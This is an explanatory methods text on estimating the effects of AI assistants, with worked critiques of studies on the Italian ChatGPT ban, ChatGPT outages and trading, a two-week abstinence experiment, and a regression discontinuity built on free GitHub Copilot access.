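Setting M to 0 gives parallel trends. Setting it to 1 allows trends to diverge as fast as they ever did before the launch, but no faster. Suppose the gap never moved by more than 1 point between terms before the launch, and then moved by 3 points in the first term afterwards. Ignoring sampling error, the possible effects are:

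| M | Effect in the first term |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 |

The result disappears at M = 3, so anyone who doubts it has to believe that the launch coincided with something three times as disruptive as anything in the earlier data. Long-run effects are harder to establish than immediate ones because divergence can build up over time. If the gap is still 3 points in the second term, δ could have moved twice, and the result disappears at M = 1.5.

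The method also allows for sampling error in the earlier gaps. Noisy data make an ordinary test of trends easier to pass, but *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that with this method, uncertainty about the earlier trends tends to widen the final interval.

If the main worry is a slow drift and not a sudden shock, researchers can assume instead that the earlier drift continued in a straight line, or bent by no more than a set amount each period. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tried both approaches:

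| Assumption about trends | Possible effect on grades (points) |
|---|---|
| Exactly parallel | −0.080 to 0.088 |
| Diverging in a straight line | −0.118 to 0.057 |
| Diverging as fast as the worst term before the pandemic (M = 1) | −0.528 to 0.580 |

These intervals use the years before the pandemic as their baseline, so they correspond to the estimate of 0.010. All three include zero, so there was no positive result to overturn. But at M = 1, the effect is no longer necessarily small, since ChatGPT could have raised grades by nearly two steps, from a B to almost an A−, or lowered them by nearly as much. The study can rule out an increase of more than 0.11 points only if trends were much closer to parallel than its data can show.

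M = 1 may not be cautious enough. The benchmark comes from ordinary terms between 2016 and 2019, and the recovery from the pandemic could have disturbed grades more than anything did in those terms. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method to let researchers weight some earlier periods more heavily than others, but they still have to judge which periods resemble the one after the launch.

### Bias in the exposure score

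Rambachan and Roth's method takes the exposure score as given, but researchers have to build it, and their choices can change the answer. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues repeated their analysis with scores based on syllabuses from different years:

| Years used to score courses | Estimate if the pandemic's effect wore off | Estimate if it persisted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 2015–2019 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
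| 2015–2022 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| 2022 | 0.078 | 0.060 |
| 2020–2022 | 0.115 | 0.060 |

Basing the exposure score on 2019 rather than 2022, the year just before the launch, avoids partly measuring how each course responded to the pandemic. A course that had temporarily swapped its exam for an essay, for example, would look highly exposed in 2022. The drawback is that the 2019 data give a less up-to-date picture of each course.

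Scoring courses for exposure after the launch is even riskier, because instructors may change their assessments in response to ChatGPT. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues note that a study of an Israeli university by Hausman and colleagues let courses move in and out of the exposed group from year to year. The Israeli study found higher grades in exposed courses, but no clear effect when it kept each course's score from before generative AI arrived.

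Using a language model to score courses also introduces errors. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues used one to score 36,357 syllabuses and checked its scores against people's scores for 525. The model's scores were off by an average of 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. If such errors are random, they make exposed and unexposed courses harder to tell apart and pull the estimate towards zero, though errors of this size would shrink it by less than a tenth.

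Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make an effect appear where there is none. The training data of a model built after 2022 may include reports that students were abandoning a homework site for ChatGPT, and the model may rate the site as exposed for that reason. The score would then partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to predict. The household study may have this problem even though its browsing data come from 2021, because its instructions to the model drew on a 2025 analysis of what people used the chatbot Claude for and on features that ChatGPT gained in 2023. A language model also used the same lists of activities to classify sites as leisure, so a mistake in a list could affect both the exposure score and the outcome.

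Researchers can reduce the risk by having people score a sample without knowing how the outcome changed, and by finalizing the instructions before looking at the results. Even a score without errors depends on what its designers think ChatGPT changes. Chirikov's score counts writing and coding tasks, while Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' score counts unsupervised work. A take-home physics problem set would raise only the second score, so a physics course could be among the most exposed in one study and among the least exposed in the other.

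## What happens when an assistant is suddenly taken away?

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority banned it over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked users in Italy until the ban ended on 28 April. Programmers in Italy didn't choose to stop using ChatGPT, and the reason for the ban was unrelated to how much work they were about to do. Researchers could therefore compare them with programmers in nearby countries that still had access, without having to score who was more exposed to ChatGPT. Outages provide a similar test that lasts minutes or hours, and researchers have also paid people to give up assistants temporarily.

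### Three studies of the Italian ban

Three studies of the ban used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action, so researchers can see changes from one day to the next. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. The larger paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found that output didn't clearly change overall, but that less experienced programmers did more and better work. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing by 9.6% and the learning of new skills by 8.4%.

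| Year of study | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period before the ban | 2 or 3 working days | 4 working days | 8 weeks |
| Period after it began | 2 working days, then 3 more | 4 working days | 4 weeks of the ban, then 4 weeks after it |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of projects started and code changes made or proposed each week |
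| Overall result | 50% fall among users with an affiliation | No clear change | 6.4% fall |

The 50% fall applies only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only to users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Among these users, the chance of releasing something on a given day was about 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The group included only about 960 Italians, so the estimate amounts to about 23 fewer releases over two days, counting at most one per person per day. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 9% fall to a 91% fall.

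Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested three broader measures of activity, and repeated all four tests on users with no listed organisation. None of the other seven results was statistically significant, so the one positive result could well be due to chance.

### Did beginners work better without ChatGPT?

The 2024 study counted any productive action, such as adding code to a project or reviewing someone else's. Across all users, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the chance of doing such work on a given day. But users closed about a third fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and missing features.

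Among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about 8%. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed code changes, with one measure of this rising by 46%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. If this explanation is right, the findings reflect the ChatGPT of early 2023 and are weak evidence about the effects of today's much better programming assistants.

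The evidence that less experienced users did more work during the ban is weak. They were also active on GitHub for about 16% longer each day, so they may have done more because they spent more time on it. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban. The test estimated a 1.6 percentage point increase in the chance of productive work among less experienced users, compared with 1.9 points for the real ban. The placebo estimate is too imprecise to establish or rule out an Easter effect.

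The evidence is better for quality than for quantity. The placebo estimate for accepted changes was less than half the size of the real one. The real estimate also remained significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, while most of the results on quantity did not.

The week before the ban may also have been unusual. In a second placebo test, which compared that week with the one before it, less experienced Italians contributed less accepted code than expected just before the ban, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Some of the improvement after the ban could therefore have been a return to normal.

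### What the longer study adds

Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users to French and Portuguese users with similar profiles and past activity. During the four-week ban, Italians started projects and made or proposed code changes 6.4% less often than expected (95% confidence interval about 2% to 10%). After the ban, their activity returned to its earlier level relative to the other countries, which makes it less likely that an unrelated Italian trend caused the drop.

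The 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing is much harder to attribute to ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues measured knowledge sharing by counting code reviews, issues and discussions. If ChatGPT encouraged these activities, they should have fallen during the ban, but the estimated fall was only 2.8% and not statistically significant. The 9.6% compares the four weeks after the ban with the eight weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so having access can't explain the difference.

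Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's return freed up time for helping others, but ChatGPT should have freed up the same time before the ban. The largest increase, 21%, came in the third week after access returned, and the estimates for the other three weeks were smaller and not significant. People might have been catching up on reviews they had put off, which would be an effect of the interruption rather than of ChatGPT. Something else that happened in Italy that month could also explain the increase.

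The result on skills at least comes from the right period. Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, but the drop is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 1% rise. Using a language for the first time is also an imperfect measure of skill, because a programmer can paste in code from ChatGPT without learning to write it.

### Why do the studies disagree?

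The overall results conflict less than they appear to. A 3% fall in output is within the confidence intervals of both larger studies, although they measure output differently. The studies disagree more seriously about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users became 15.2% less productive during the ban, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the newer half did more work.

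Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture how software development works. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week, which includes the same four days. The estimated fall was close to zero by the third week and about 7% in the fourth.

Differences in measurement may matter more. Suppose a programmer with ChatGPT makes 20 code changes on Monday and takes Tuesday off. Without it, she makes 6 on each day. She is now active on twice as many days but makes 40% fewer changes, so one study would record a rise and the other a fall. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results were similar when they counted actions instead of active days, so measurement explains at most part of the disagreement. The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner.

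All three studies also overstate how precise their estimates are. As with Change.org's petition tool, access changed for a whole country at once, but the studies calculate uncertainty as if the ban had affected thousands of Italians separately. Ordinary differences between countries could easily produce a gap of a few percentage points in either direction, and the three studies together don't establish whether beginners gained or lost.

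### Getting round the ban

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other European countries. The difference faded over the next three days. Use of a hard-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 10% higher than predicted over the week.

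The time people spent getting round the ban breaks the exclusion restriction, because it lowers output even among people who keep using ChatGPT. Suppose 40 of a group of 100 programmers use ChatGPT, and it has no effect on how much they produce. On the first day of the ban, 30 of them spend two hours of an eight-hour day setting up a VPN and then keep using ChatGPT. The other 10 stop using it. The 30 lose a quarter of their output, so the group's average output falls by 7.5%, while the share using ChatGPT falls by 10 percentage points. A researcher who divides the fall in output by the fall in use would conclude that ChatGPT raises a user's output by 75%.

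Once VPNs are working, they cause the opposite problem. Now suppose losing ChatGPT does cut a programmer's output by 20%. If all 40 users in a group of 100 programmers had stopped, average output would have fallen by 8%. Because 30 are still using it, average output falls by only 2%. Dividing that 2% by the 10-percentage-point fall in use would give the correct 20%, but none of the three studies recorded who was still using ChatGPT, so they could estimate only the effect of the ban.

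Together, the two problems could produce the pattern in the 2023 study, a sharp fall for two days followed by a recovery, whether or not ChatGPT was useful. Kreitmeir and Raschky themselves attribute the fall to time spent getting around the ban.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs could only make their estimate too small. To check, they looked at the first week alone, when they assumed few people had a VPN, and found similar effects. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, so the first week is when time lost to getting a VPN would have distorted the estimate most.

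Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type and remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by similar amounts on projects in languages that Copilot supported and languages it didn't, which suggests that few people used it as a replacement. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Bard and Claude were also accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, both after the ban.

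Another profession provides better evidence on use. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) examines financial analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text. During the ban, signs of AI use fell among analysts in Italy, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Comparing analysts of the same company is a strong design because news about the company affects both groups. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-written, as expected if they resulted from losing ChatGPT. Time spent setting up VPNs could still explain some of the gap in forecasts, since the heaviest users had the most reason to set one up.

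### Outages and the stock market

An outage is in effect a short, unplanned ban. It usually ends before people can reorganise their work, and a service that fails 20 times provides 20 tests instead of one. An unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with most of those outages. But researchers can study only behaviour that changes within hours and is recorded by the minute.

Stock trading meets both conditions. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages that overlapped with American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted two hours on average, and trading volume fell significantly. Two articles from the researchers' university give different estimates of the drop. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock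 market* puts it at roughly 6%.

According to Chong, trading began to fall markedly only about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed, which suggests that investors were using it to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. We would expect both patterns if investors missed ChatGPT's help with reading the news.

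*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. It compares trading by retail investors (private individuals) in each five-minute interval of an outage with their trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, their trading volume was 5.6% lower and they made 6.3% fewer trades. The sample has more than 1.5 million observations but only 21 outages, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop in volume is wide, from about 1% to 10%.

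The paper includes a placebo test that treated the day before each outage as if the outage had happened then. This test is weaker evidence that the outages caused the fall in trading than the paper claims. Neither placebo estimate was significant, but both were negative, with *t*-statistics of −1.34 and −1.64, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. Trading may already have been a little low the day before, when ChatGPT was working.

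All the comparison days come before the outage, so if trading had been drifting down for a week for some other reason, the estimated effect of the outage would include that drift. Comparing each outage with days on both sides of it would remove a steady drift.

Other evidence also suggests that the effect is real. He got similar results after excluding company news, major economic announcements and outages that began near the start of trading. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which retail investors' trades began to follow an AI-generated measure of sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. This link weakened during outages, which makes it less likely that its appearance at the launch was a coincidence.

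It is less clear whether investors trade better with ChatGPT. Both outage studies found that prices fluctuated less while it was down. Cheng and colleagues think this is because fewer people were trading on useful information, and they estimate that ChatGPT makes prices more informative in the long run. According to the other study, by He, investors who get similar answers from ChatGPT make similar trades and overreact together. In her data, stocks moved together less during outages. But she couldn't see what anyone had asked ChatGPT or link its answers to trades, so the outages are better evidence that investors use ChatGPT than of how it affects their judgement.

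Some of the fall in trading during an outage may also come from investors who waited to trade until ChatGPT was working again. Researchers could check whether trading was unusually high in the hours afterwards. If it was, the outage mainly delayed trading rather than reducing it.

### When demand causes the outage

An outage is a good natural experiment only if it comes at a time that would otherwise have been ordinary. Heavy use can itself bring down a service. During an outage in July 2023, Fortune (2023) tried to log in to ChatGPT and got a message saying that its systems were "a bit busy". Whatever was sending people to ChatGPT may have been changing their behaviour in other ways too:

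*estimate = effect of the outage + difference between that time and an ordinary one*

Suppose important news breaks, investors rush to ChatGPT, and the service fails. Without the outage, trading would have been 4% above normal. If the outage cuts it by 10%, trading ends up only about 6% below normal, so a researcher who compares it with normal trading underestimates the effect. Surges like this would make the published estimates of the effect on trading too small.

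With other outcomes, the bias can make an outage appear to have an effect when it has none. If an assistant goes down because students overload it the night before an exam, they will also see less of their friends that night. A researcher who compared that night with an ordinary evening might conclude that losing the assistant made students less sociable.

The best protection is to know why the service failed. Causes were found for 11 of the 21 outages, including software bugs, unstable databases and a power failure at a cloud company's data centre. None had an obvious connection with the stock market. No cause was found for the other 10, so heavy demand may have contributed to some of them. Repeating the analysis using only outages with a known technical cause would be a useful test, although 11 events would give a less precise answer.

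Even a random technical fault can violate the exclusion restriction. A power failure at a data centre has nothing to do with what investors want, but it may also take down a news site or trading app that uses the same data centre. Cheng and colleagues searched the news for other services that failed during the eight outages they studied and found none. This search should have caught a large failure, but perhaps not a brief problem at one broker.

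### Two weeks without an assistant

Outages are too short to show whether an assistant affects people's friendships, and the Italian studies didn't measure this. Zhao and colleagues tested it between May and July 2026 by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

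Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. This is a small change. Someone who had been lonelier than half of the participants would now be lonelier than about 46% of them. People in the 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. They didn't report working longer hours, and the study found no significant effect on their mood or general well-being.

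Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so giving up a chatbot companion can't fully explain the result. Zhao and colleagues think assistants replace small requests for help that would otherwise bring people into contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Of the 14-day group's written answers, 7.7% mentioned turning to other people for help they would have sought from AI, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Giving up any absorbing website might also free up time or reduce distractions.

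Uneven dropout can still bias the experiment's results despite random assignment. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the 14-day group would look better by comparison. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after giving more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, but this corrects only for differences they measured.

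The groups also differed in more than their use of AI. People who completed the 14 days received $80, and those who completed one day received $5.71. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to become more sociable. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem by having everyone give something up, but one day is a much smaller commitment than two weeks.

Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. The 14-day group said they were using AI less, but the account records that participants shared showed no significant difference. If their use had returned to normal, the lower loneliness must have come from new habits or from something about the experience of stopping. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which they hadn't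 when the experiment ended. Pride in completing a challenge might explain this change just as well as the absence of AI.

### Losing a tool is not the reverse of gaining it

A person who stops using an assistant may not go back to being as she was before she had it, because a year of use may have changed her skills, her habits and what other people expect of her. These results therefore don't establish that starting to use ChatGPT makes people lonelier by the same amount.

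Suppose someone took 10 hours to write a report before she had an assistant, and takes 7 hours with it. How long she takes in the first week after losing it depends on what the year did to her:

| | Before the assistant | With the assistant | First week without it | Gain from having it | Cost of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is out of practice | 10 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
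| She learned from the assistant | 10 hours | 7 hours | 9 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |

In general:

*cost of losing it = gain from having it + lasting change caused by use*

The last term is the time she takes after losing the assistant minus the time she would take if she had never had it. It is +2 hours if she is out of practice and −1 hour if she learned something from using it. A study of a ban measures how much longer work takes when people lose the assistant. It can't separate the two terms on the right without data on people who never had one, and many professions have few such people left.

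The lasting change is in how work is organized as well as in people's skills. A manager may have set a deadline assuming that everyone has an assistant, or a firm may have stopped training people to do the task by hand. A colleague who used to answer questions may no longer be available. These changes make the loss worse at first, but people can rebuild the old arrangements, so the effect of losing an assistant may be very different after a year than in the first week.

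People also react differently to a loss they expect to be brief. An investor can wait out a two-hour outage, and a participant can put off a difficult spreadsheet until a two-week experiment ends, but neither could do so if the assistant were gone for good. Short withdrawals can therefore understate the permanent effect, because people postpone the tasks they most need help with. They can also exaggerate it, because people haven't had time to adapt.

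Researchers can look for signs of a lasting change by comparing people who have used an assistant for different lengths of time. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had older ChatGPT accounts, while daily time spent on AI made no difference. This fits the idea that assistants gradually replace habits of asking other people. But the experiment didn't randomise when people joined ChatGPT, so those who joined early may differ from those who joined later in many other ways.

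A withdrawal can still be worth studying because it shows how much people have come to rely on an assistant. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries and interviews to follow knowledge workers through four days without AI models, because people often notice how much they depend on a technology only when it stops working. A company deciding whether it needs a backup for ChatGPT should care about the harm from losing it, but a school deciding whether to introduce an assistant needs to know what pupils would gain from having it, including what they would be able to do without it later.

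The Italian ban came closer to undoing the introduction of an assistant than a similar ban would today. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so most Italians who used it had recently done the same work without it. By 2026, many programmers had used assistants for years, and some had never held a job without one. A ban now would probably reduce output much more, but partly because people have changed since then, and not only because assistants can do more.

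## What can a cut-off in eligibility, age or school grade show?

The Italian ban affected a whole country, so researchers had only one treated group. A cut-off can separate people within the same country, company or school. Suppose a university gives a free AI tutor to students who score below 50 on an entrance test. One lucky guess can be the difference between a 49 and a 50, whereas students who score 20 and 80 differ in many ways. If students who scored 49 ask classmates for help much less often than students who scored 50, the tutor is the most likely reason.

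Economists call this method regression discontinuity. According to *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), Thistlethwaite and Campbell proposed it in 1960 to study an honorary certificate for students whose test scores were above a threshold.

### How the comparison works

The test score is the running variable, meaning the score, rank, age or date that decides who gets access. Let R be a student's score minus 50, and let D be 1 for students below the cut-off and 0 for everyone else. The researcher fits a straight line on each side:

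*Y<sub>i</sub> = a + βD<sub>i</sub> + cR<sub>i</sub> + d(D<sub>i</sub> × R<sub>i</sub>) + error*

β is the jump, the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

The researcher also has to choose a bandwidth, which is how close to the cut-off students must score to be included. Suppose students ask for help 0.1 more times a week for each point lower they score, and the tutor has no effect. Among students within 10 points of the cut-off, those below it will ask about once a week more than those above it. Within 2 points, the difference is only about 0.2. Fitting a sloping line on each side of the cut-off removes this difference if the relationship is straight, but if it is curved, the lines can still show a false jump. A narrower bandwidth reduces that risk but includes fewer students, so the estimate is less precise. Researchers commonly choose the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared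 error, which includes error from both the curve and the smaller sample.

The method assumes that without the tutor, the average outcome would have changed smoothly across the cut-off. The assumption fails if something else changes there, for example if students below 50 also get a human mentor. It also fails if students can manipulate their scores. Those who badly want the tutor might get a question wrong on purpose, so the students who scored 49 would be unusually keen.

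Manipulation usually leaves too many people just on one side of the cut-off. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) describes a simple test of counting the people close to the cut-off and checking whether a fair coin could have split them that way. A split of 53 to 47 is unremarkable, but 80 to 20 would suggest manipulation. A more formal density test estimates how common each score is on either side and checks for a break at the cut-off. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) recommends also checking whether characteristics such as age or earlier grades jump there.

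In a sharp design, everyone on one side of the cut-off gets the treatment and nobody on the other side does. In a fuzzy design, crossing the cut-off only makes treatment more likely. Most cut-offs for AI assistants are fuzzy, because some eligible people ignore the offer and some ineligible people get an assistant another way. As with any other instrument, dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in use gives the effect on compliers, but only those near the cut-off.

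### Free Copilot for leading developers

GitHub put its coding assistant, Copilot, on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month after a free trial. It also offered a free year to people who maintain popular open-source software, which anyone can use and change. GitHub ranked the software projects by a secret formula and gave free access to the maintainers of projects above a secret cut-off.

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used this threshold as a natural experiment in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*. Two of the five researchers worked for GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, and the team could see who had used Copilot. They gave each developer the best rank any of her projects had reached so far, and compared developers within 100 ranks of the threshold. They left out anyone who had used Copilot during its earlier free preview.

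The design is fuzzy. GitHub didn't tell maintainers that they qualified, so they had to visit the Copilot website to find out, and developers who didn't qualify could still take the trial or pay. The results for the first year were:

| | Just outside the cut-off | Jump with free access |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used Copilot | 10.0% | +6.14 points |
| Days of Copilot use | 2.1 | +6.9 |
| Coding as a share of activity | 43.4% | +5.4 points |
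| Project management as a share of activity | 40.2% | −10.0 points |

Coding includes adding code, starting projects and proposing changes to other people's. Project management includes sorting bug reports, assigning work and reviewing other developers' changes. The two shares don't have to offset each other because developers also do things that belong to neither group, as the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025) points out.

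Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that Copilot helps developers solve problems they would otherwise have taken to other people. The effects were larger for developers with newer accounts and fewer followers. They were also largest in the first year, when project management fell by as much as 27% of its usual level. The drop later settled at about 8%.

Developers knew neither the formula nor the threshold, so they could hardly have manipulated their ranks. The statistical tests are weaker evidence against manipulation. The density test estimated 478 fewer weekly records per rank on the eligible side, compared with an average of more than 1,000. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,300 fewer to 340 more, so the test could have missed a large imbalance. The researchers also found no significant jump at the threshold in followers, account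 age or two other characteristics, but the margin of error for followers allows a difference of 30% in either direction.

### Dividing the effect by take-up

A fall of 10 points is hard to reconcile with how few developers used Copilot. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the effects on compliers are much larger than the effects of access, but they don't publish the figures, so the calculation below is not theirs. If free access changed project management only by getting more people to use Copilot, the effect on compliers is:

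*−10.0 points ÷ 0.0614 = −163 points*

This is impossible, because nobody can cut a share of her activity by more than 100 points. A complier who resembled the average developer had only 40 points to lose. The same division gives strange answers for other outcomes in the study:

| Outcome | Just outside the cut-off | Jump | Implied effect on compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 40.2% | −10.0 points | −163 points |
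| Coding | 43.4% | +5.4 points | +87 points |
| People the developer works with | 22 | −17 | −281 |
| Programming languages encountered | 9.2 | +1.8 | +29 |

The coding figure is possible only for compliers who would otherwise have spent less than 13% of their activity on coding.

The division would be misleading if the two figures came from very different developers. The figure for ever using Copilot comes from 4,268 developers, each counted once, while the main estimates for coding and project management come from 269,546 weekly records. But Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the effects using 215,169 weekly records, the same number they used to measure weekly Copilot use, and again got +5.4 and −10.0 points. In those records, Copilot use rose by 0.125 days a week, or about 6.5 days a year, close to the 6.9 days in the smaller sample. The difference in samples is therefore unlikely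 to explain the problem.

It also doesn't come from an outdated draft. The headline figures are the same in an earlier version of the paper, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues' *Generative AI and Distributed Work* (2024), and in a version later than the one described here.

Counting only new users may be too strict, because free access also let people who would have tried Copilot anyway use it for longer. But only about 16% of eligible developers near the cut-off used Copilot. Even if free access affected all of them, they would have had to cut project management by an average of 62 points to produce an overall fall of 10 points. Even if everyone affected gave up project management entirely, a 10-point fall would require free access to have affected at least a quarter of developers.

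### What could explain the mismatch?

GitHub's records may have missed some Copilot use. In the later version, the researchers say they couldn't count people who used it through an employer's licence. But missing use could explain the mismatch only if there was much more of it on the eligible side. Use through employers' licences was probably more common on the ineligible side, since developers who already have free access have less need for a licence. In addition, 45.5% of the recorded Copilot use came in weeks when the developer did no public work. The study measures only public work, so much of the recorded use may have had little to do with the outcome.

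The trend in project management across ranks could also be curved. More popular projects attract more bug reports and proposed changes, so project management probably varies with rank even without Copilot. When Hoffmann and colleagues allowed for a simple curve on each side, the fall in project management was 11.4 points, so a curve of that kind doesn't explain the fall. The estimate is more sensitive to the bandwidth. It is −10.0 points within 51 ranks of the threshold but only −5.1 within 38. The published standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3 points are far too small for chance to explain the difference. Either the trend near the threshold is too irregular for straight lines to fit, or the published standard errors are much too small.

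The standard errors are probably too small. The 215,169 weekly records come from 5,521 developers, or about 39 weeks each, and the regression treats each week as independent. But the researchers measured each share cumulatively, so a developer's figure barely changes from one week to the next. If all of a developer's weeks carried the same information, the standard error would be about six times larger, or roughly 1 point. Maintainers of the same project also share its rank and workload, which would increase the uncertainty further.

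Noise in the take-up estimate isn't enough to explain the problem. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in ever using Copilot runs from about 1.6 to 10.6 points. Even at the top of that range, compliers would have had to cut project management by 94 points.

Something other than Copilot may also differ at the threshold. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Boysel argues that only access differs, because developers just above and below it are roughly identical. But starring, which means bookmarking a project with a click, rose by 4.5 percentage points from 3.5% of activity, and Copilot doesn't star projects for people. It may have led them to explore more projects and star those they liked, but so large a change among so few new users suggests that the two groups differed for other reasons.

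Copilot could also have affected developers who never used it. Every maintainer of a project qualifies at the same time, so one maintainer who fixes bugs faster with Copilot may leave less for the others to manage. That would be a real effect of free access, but the division would wrongly attribute all of it to Copilot's users. Copilot can also add to colleagues' work. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers* that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot's introduction.

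If the groups already differed, comparing each developer with her own past should shrink the estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues made this difference-in-differences comparison for developers near the threshold, from a year before Copilot's general release to a year after. Project management fell by only 1.1 points and coding rose by 0.4. Assuming the same take-up, those figures imply that project management fell by 18 points among compliers and coding rose by 7, which are large changes but possible.

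In the later version, the researchers replaced this check with a similar one on a larger sample, in which project management fell by 3.3 points. That implies a fall of 54 points among compliers, which is again larger than the average developer's share of project management. Both checks may understate the change, because a cumulative share can include work from before Copilot's release, so neither establishes the right figure.

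Copilot may well have moved some developers from managing projects to writing code. But the 10-point fall can't measure how much Copilot changed its users' work. The fall can be a true effect of free access only if Copilot also greatly changed the work of people who never used it.

### Age limits on companion apps

Many companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have a minimum age, but no published study appears to have used one as a cut-off. If the limit is 18, a researcher could compare people just before and just after their 18th birthdays, with age in days as the running variable.

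People can lie to an app about their date of birth, even though they can't change it. The app's records might show suspiciously many users who claim to have just turned 18, so the researcher would need true birth dates from another source, such as school records. Lying also makes the first stage smaller. If 12% of people just under 18 use the app and 15% of those just over 18 do, turning 18 raises use by only 3 points.

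Depending on the country, people who turn 18 may also become able to vote, sign contracts, buy alcohol or use other apps with the same age limit. With a first stage of only 3 points, even a small effect of these changes would badly distort the estimate. The researcher can measure any jump at 18 in data from before companion apps existed and subtract it. This assumes that, apart from access to companion apps, turning 18 has the same effect in both periods.

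The short time since the cut-off is harder to fix. Someone who turned 18 last week has had the app for only a week, which may be enough to change how many messages she sends her friends but probably not how many friends she has. Including people up to a year on either side of their 18th birthday allows more time, but those over 18 can then be up to two years older than the people they are compared with.

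If an app removes its existing users under 18 on 1 January, a user who turns 18 on 31 January loses the app for 30 days, and one who turns 18 at the end of June loses it for six months. The time lost rises gradually from zero, so an effect that builds up with time should change the slope at the cut-off instead of producing a jump. Economists call this a regression kink design. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for judging studies, groups it with regression discontinuity. A change in slope is usually harder to detect than a jump, and easier to confuse with a curve.

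### New York City's school ban

In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The ban does not cover high schools, which creates a cut-off between grades 8 and 9. Researchers could use this cut-off to study, for example, whether pupils in grade 8 turn to classmates and teachers for help more often than they would without the ban.

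Grade is a poor running variable because it comes only in whole numbers, so the researcher can't narrow the bandwidth below one grade. Date of birth is more precise, and schools use it to decide when children start. Two children born a day apart can be in different grades, but one is then among the oldest in grade 8, while the other is among the youngest in grade 9 and has had an extra year of schooling.

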